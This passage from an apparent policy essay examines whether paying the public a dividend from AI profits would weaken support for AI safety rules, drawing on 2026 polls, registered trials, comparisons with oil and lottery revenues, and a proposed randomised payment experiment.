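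Two registered trials should produce more results. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, then ask about AI regulation. Fieldwork was due in June 2026, but the registration includes no results. They also planned to tell half the participants that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses and shares, but only after the questions on regulation, so the trial can't show whether thinking about ownership changes people's views of the rules. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that will measure support for national and global AI governance.

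### Demand for a share of the profits

In July 2026 the polling firm Verasight showed 1,000 American adults seven ideas for AI policy and let them choose as many as they liked (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

Support is higher when pollsters ask about the principle. The non-profit JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, with 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans agreeing. Most groups preferred cash funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest leaned towards public ownership.

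Nearly seven in ten people supported taking half of AI companies' shares in a June survey by Verasight, and 64% did when told that Bernie Sanders was behind the idea, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders introduced his bill, so few of them can have heard the arguments against it.

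None of this shows how people would feel about safety rules once they were receiving the money. People who receive nothing from AI companies can demand both a dividend and strict safety tests without risking a smaller payment. Some supporters of a dividend may want to tax AI companies because they dislike them, and receiving a cheque might not change that dislike.

Opinions of a dividend can change a lot after payments begin. Alaskans were much more eager to keep theirs in 2017 than in 1984, soon after it started. Polls taken before an AI dividend exists could similarly understate how hard people would fight to keep it.

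People might not see a dividend from AI as fair compensation for losing their jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* found that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss. A worker with that preference could take the dividend and still want the government to slow AI down.

### How AI differs from oil and gambling

Most recipients of an AI dividend would probably also use AI, so a rule could affect both their dividend and the service they use, whereas a Georgia family can benefit from the lottery without buying a ticket. Suppose a woman values her chatbot at $600 a year and would value a better model at another $10 a month. If a safety test delayed the new model by three months, she would lose $30 of value, or 5% of what she gets from AI in a year now. If a rule shut down chatbots, she would lose the whole $600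 a year. Heavy users therefore have a strong selfish reason to oppose a ban, but only a weak one to oppose testing before release.

The worst dangers of AI would also fall on the people who benefit from it. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would also threaten people who receive a dividend. By contrast, limits on gambling do little for a family that never gambles, and a royalty owner may live hundreds of miles from the well.

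The protection from a safety rule could easily be worth more to recipients than the money they lose. Under the Sanders plan, a rule that cut payouts by 10% would cost each person about $103 a year. If a recipient values small reductions in her risk of death at $10 million per life, the rule is worth having if it lowers her yearly risk by at least slightly more than one in 100,000. A recipient who thinks AI disasters are science fiction would see no safety benefit to weigh against the $103.

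Support for safety rules may therefore depend more on how dangerous people think AI is than on how much they are paid. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. A company that wanted to defeat a safety rule might have more success disputing the risks than publicizing the dividend.

The contrast with oil has limits, because climate change also harms people who benefit from oil. A single state's drilling rule does little to prevent that harm, and voters could similarly doubt that an American AI rule would prevent much harm if they expected foreign companies to build the dangerous model anyway.

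A safety rule might protect the dividend. Suppose AI pays each resident $1,000 a year, but each year there is a 5% chance of an accident that leads the government to halt the industry and cancel that year's payment. The expected payment is $950. Now suppose a rule requires a safety test that costs companies enough to reduce the payment to $980, but cuts the chance of an accident to 2%. The expected payment rises to 0.98 × $980, or about $960. The recipient would gain about $10 a year on average, so she should support the rule for the money alone. An oil company can make a similar case for preventing spills, but one spill is less likely to stop oil production everywhere.

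### Testing a dividend directly

Researchers could settle much of this by paying people. They would recruit about 4,300 adults, record their party and their views on AI, and divide them by lottery into three equal groups:

- **AI-linked:** monthly payments for a year, about $1,000 in total, that rise and fall with AI companies' share prices.
- **Plain cash:** exactly the same amounts on the same days, with no mention of AI.
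- **Unpaid:** no monthly payments.

The AI-linked and plain-cash groups receive the same amount of money, so any difference between them would come from the connection with AI. Comparing the plain-cash group with people who receive no payment would show whether extra income alone changes people's politics, as research on lottery winners suggests it might.

The researchers would ask separately about compulsory safety tests, retraining, limits on data centres and taxes on AI profits. They would also ask people in the AI-linked group how much they expected a safety test to change their payments, then give a random half of them a realistic estimate of the change. If support for testing fell only among people who received the estimate, a dividend would pose little threat to safety rules until someone ran a campaign about how much the rules would reduce payments. The researchers would also invite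 everyone to message their member of Congress, because people who dislike a rule often do nothing about it.

If support started at 65%, researchers would need about 1,430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The payments would cost about $2.9 million.

A year of payments from a university would not reproduce decades of government cheques, or the party loyalties and advertising that would surround them. If Congress passed a real dividend, it could randomly choose some residents to get their first payment six months early, so that researchers could compare them with people still waiting. The comparison would probably understate the dividend's effect, because the people still waiting would already expect the money.
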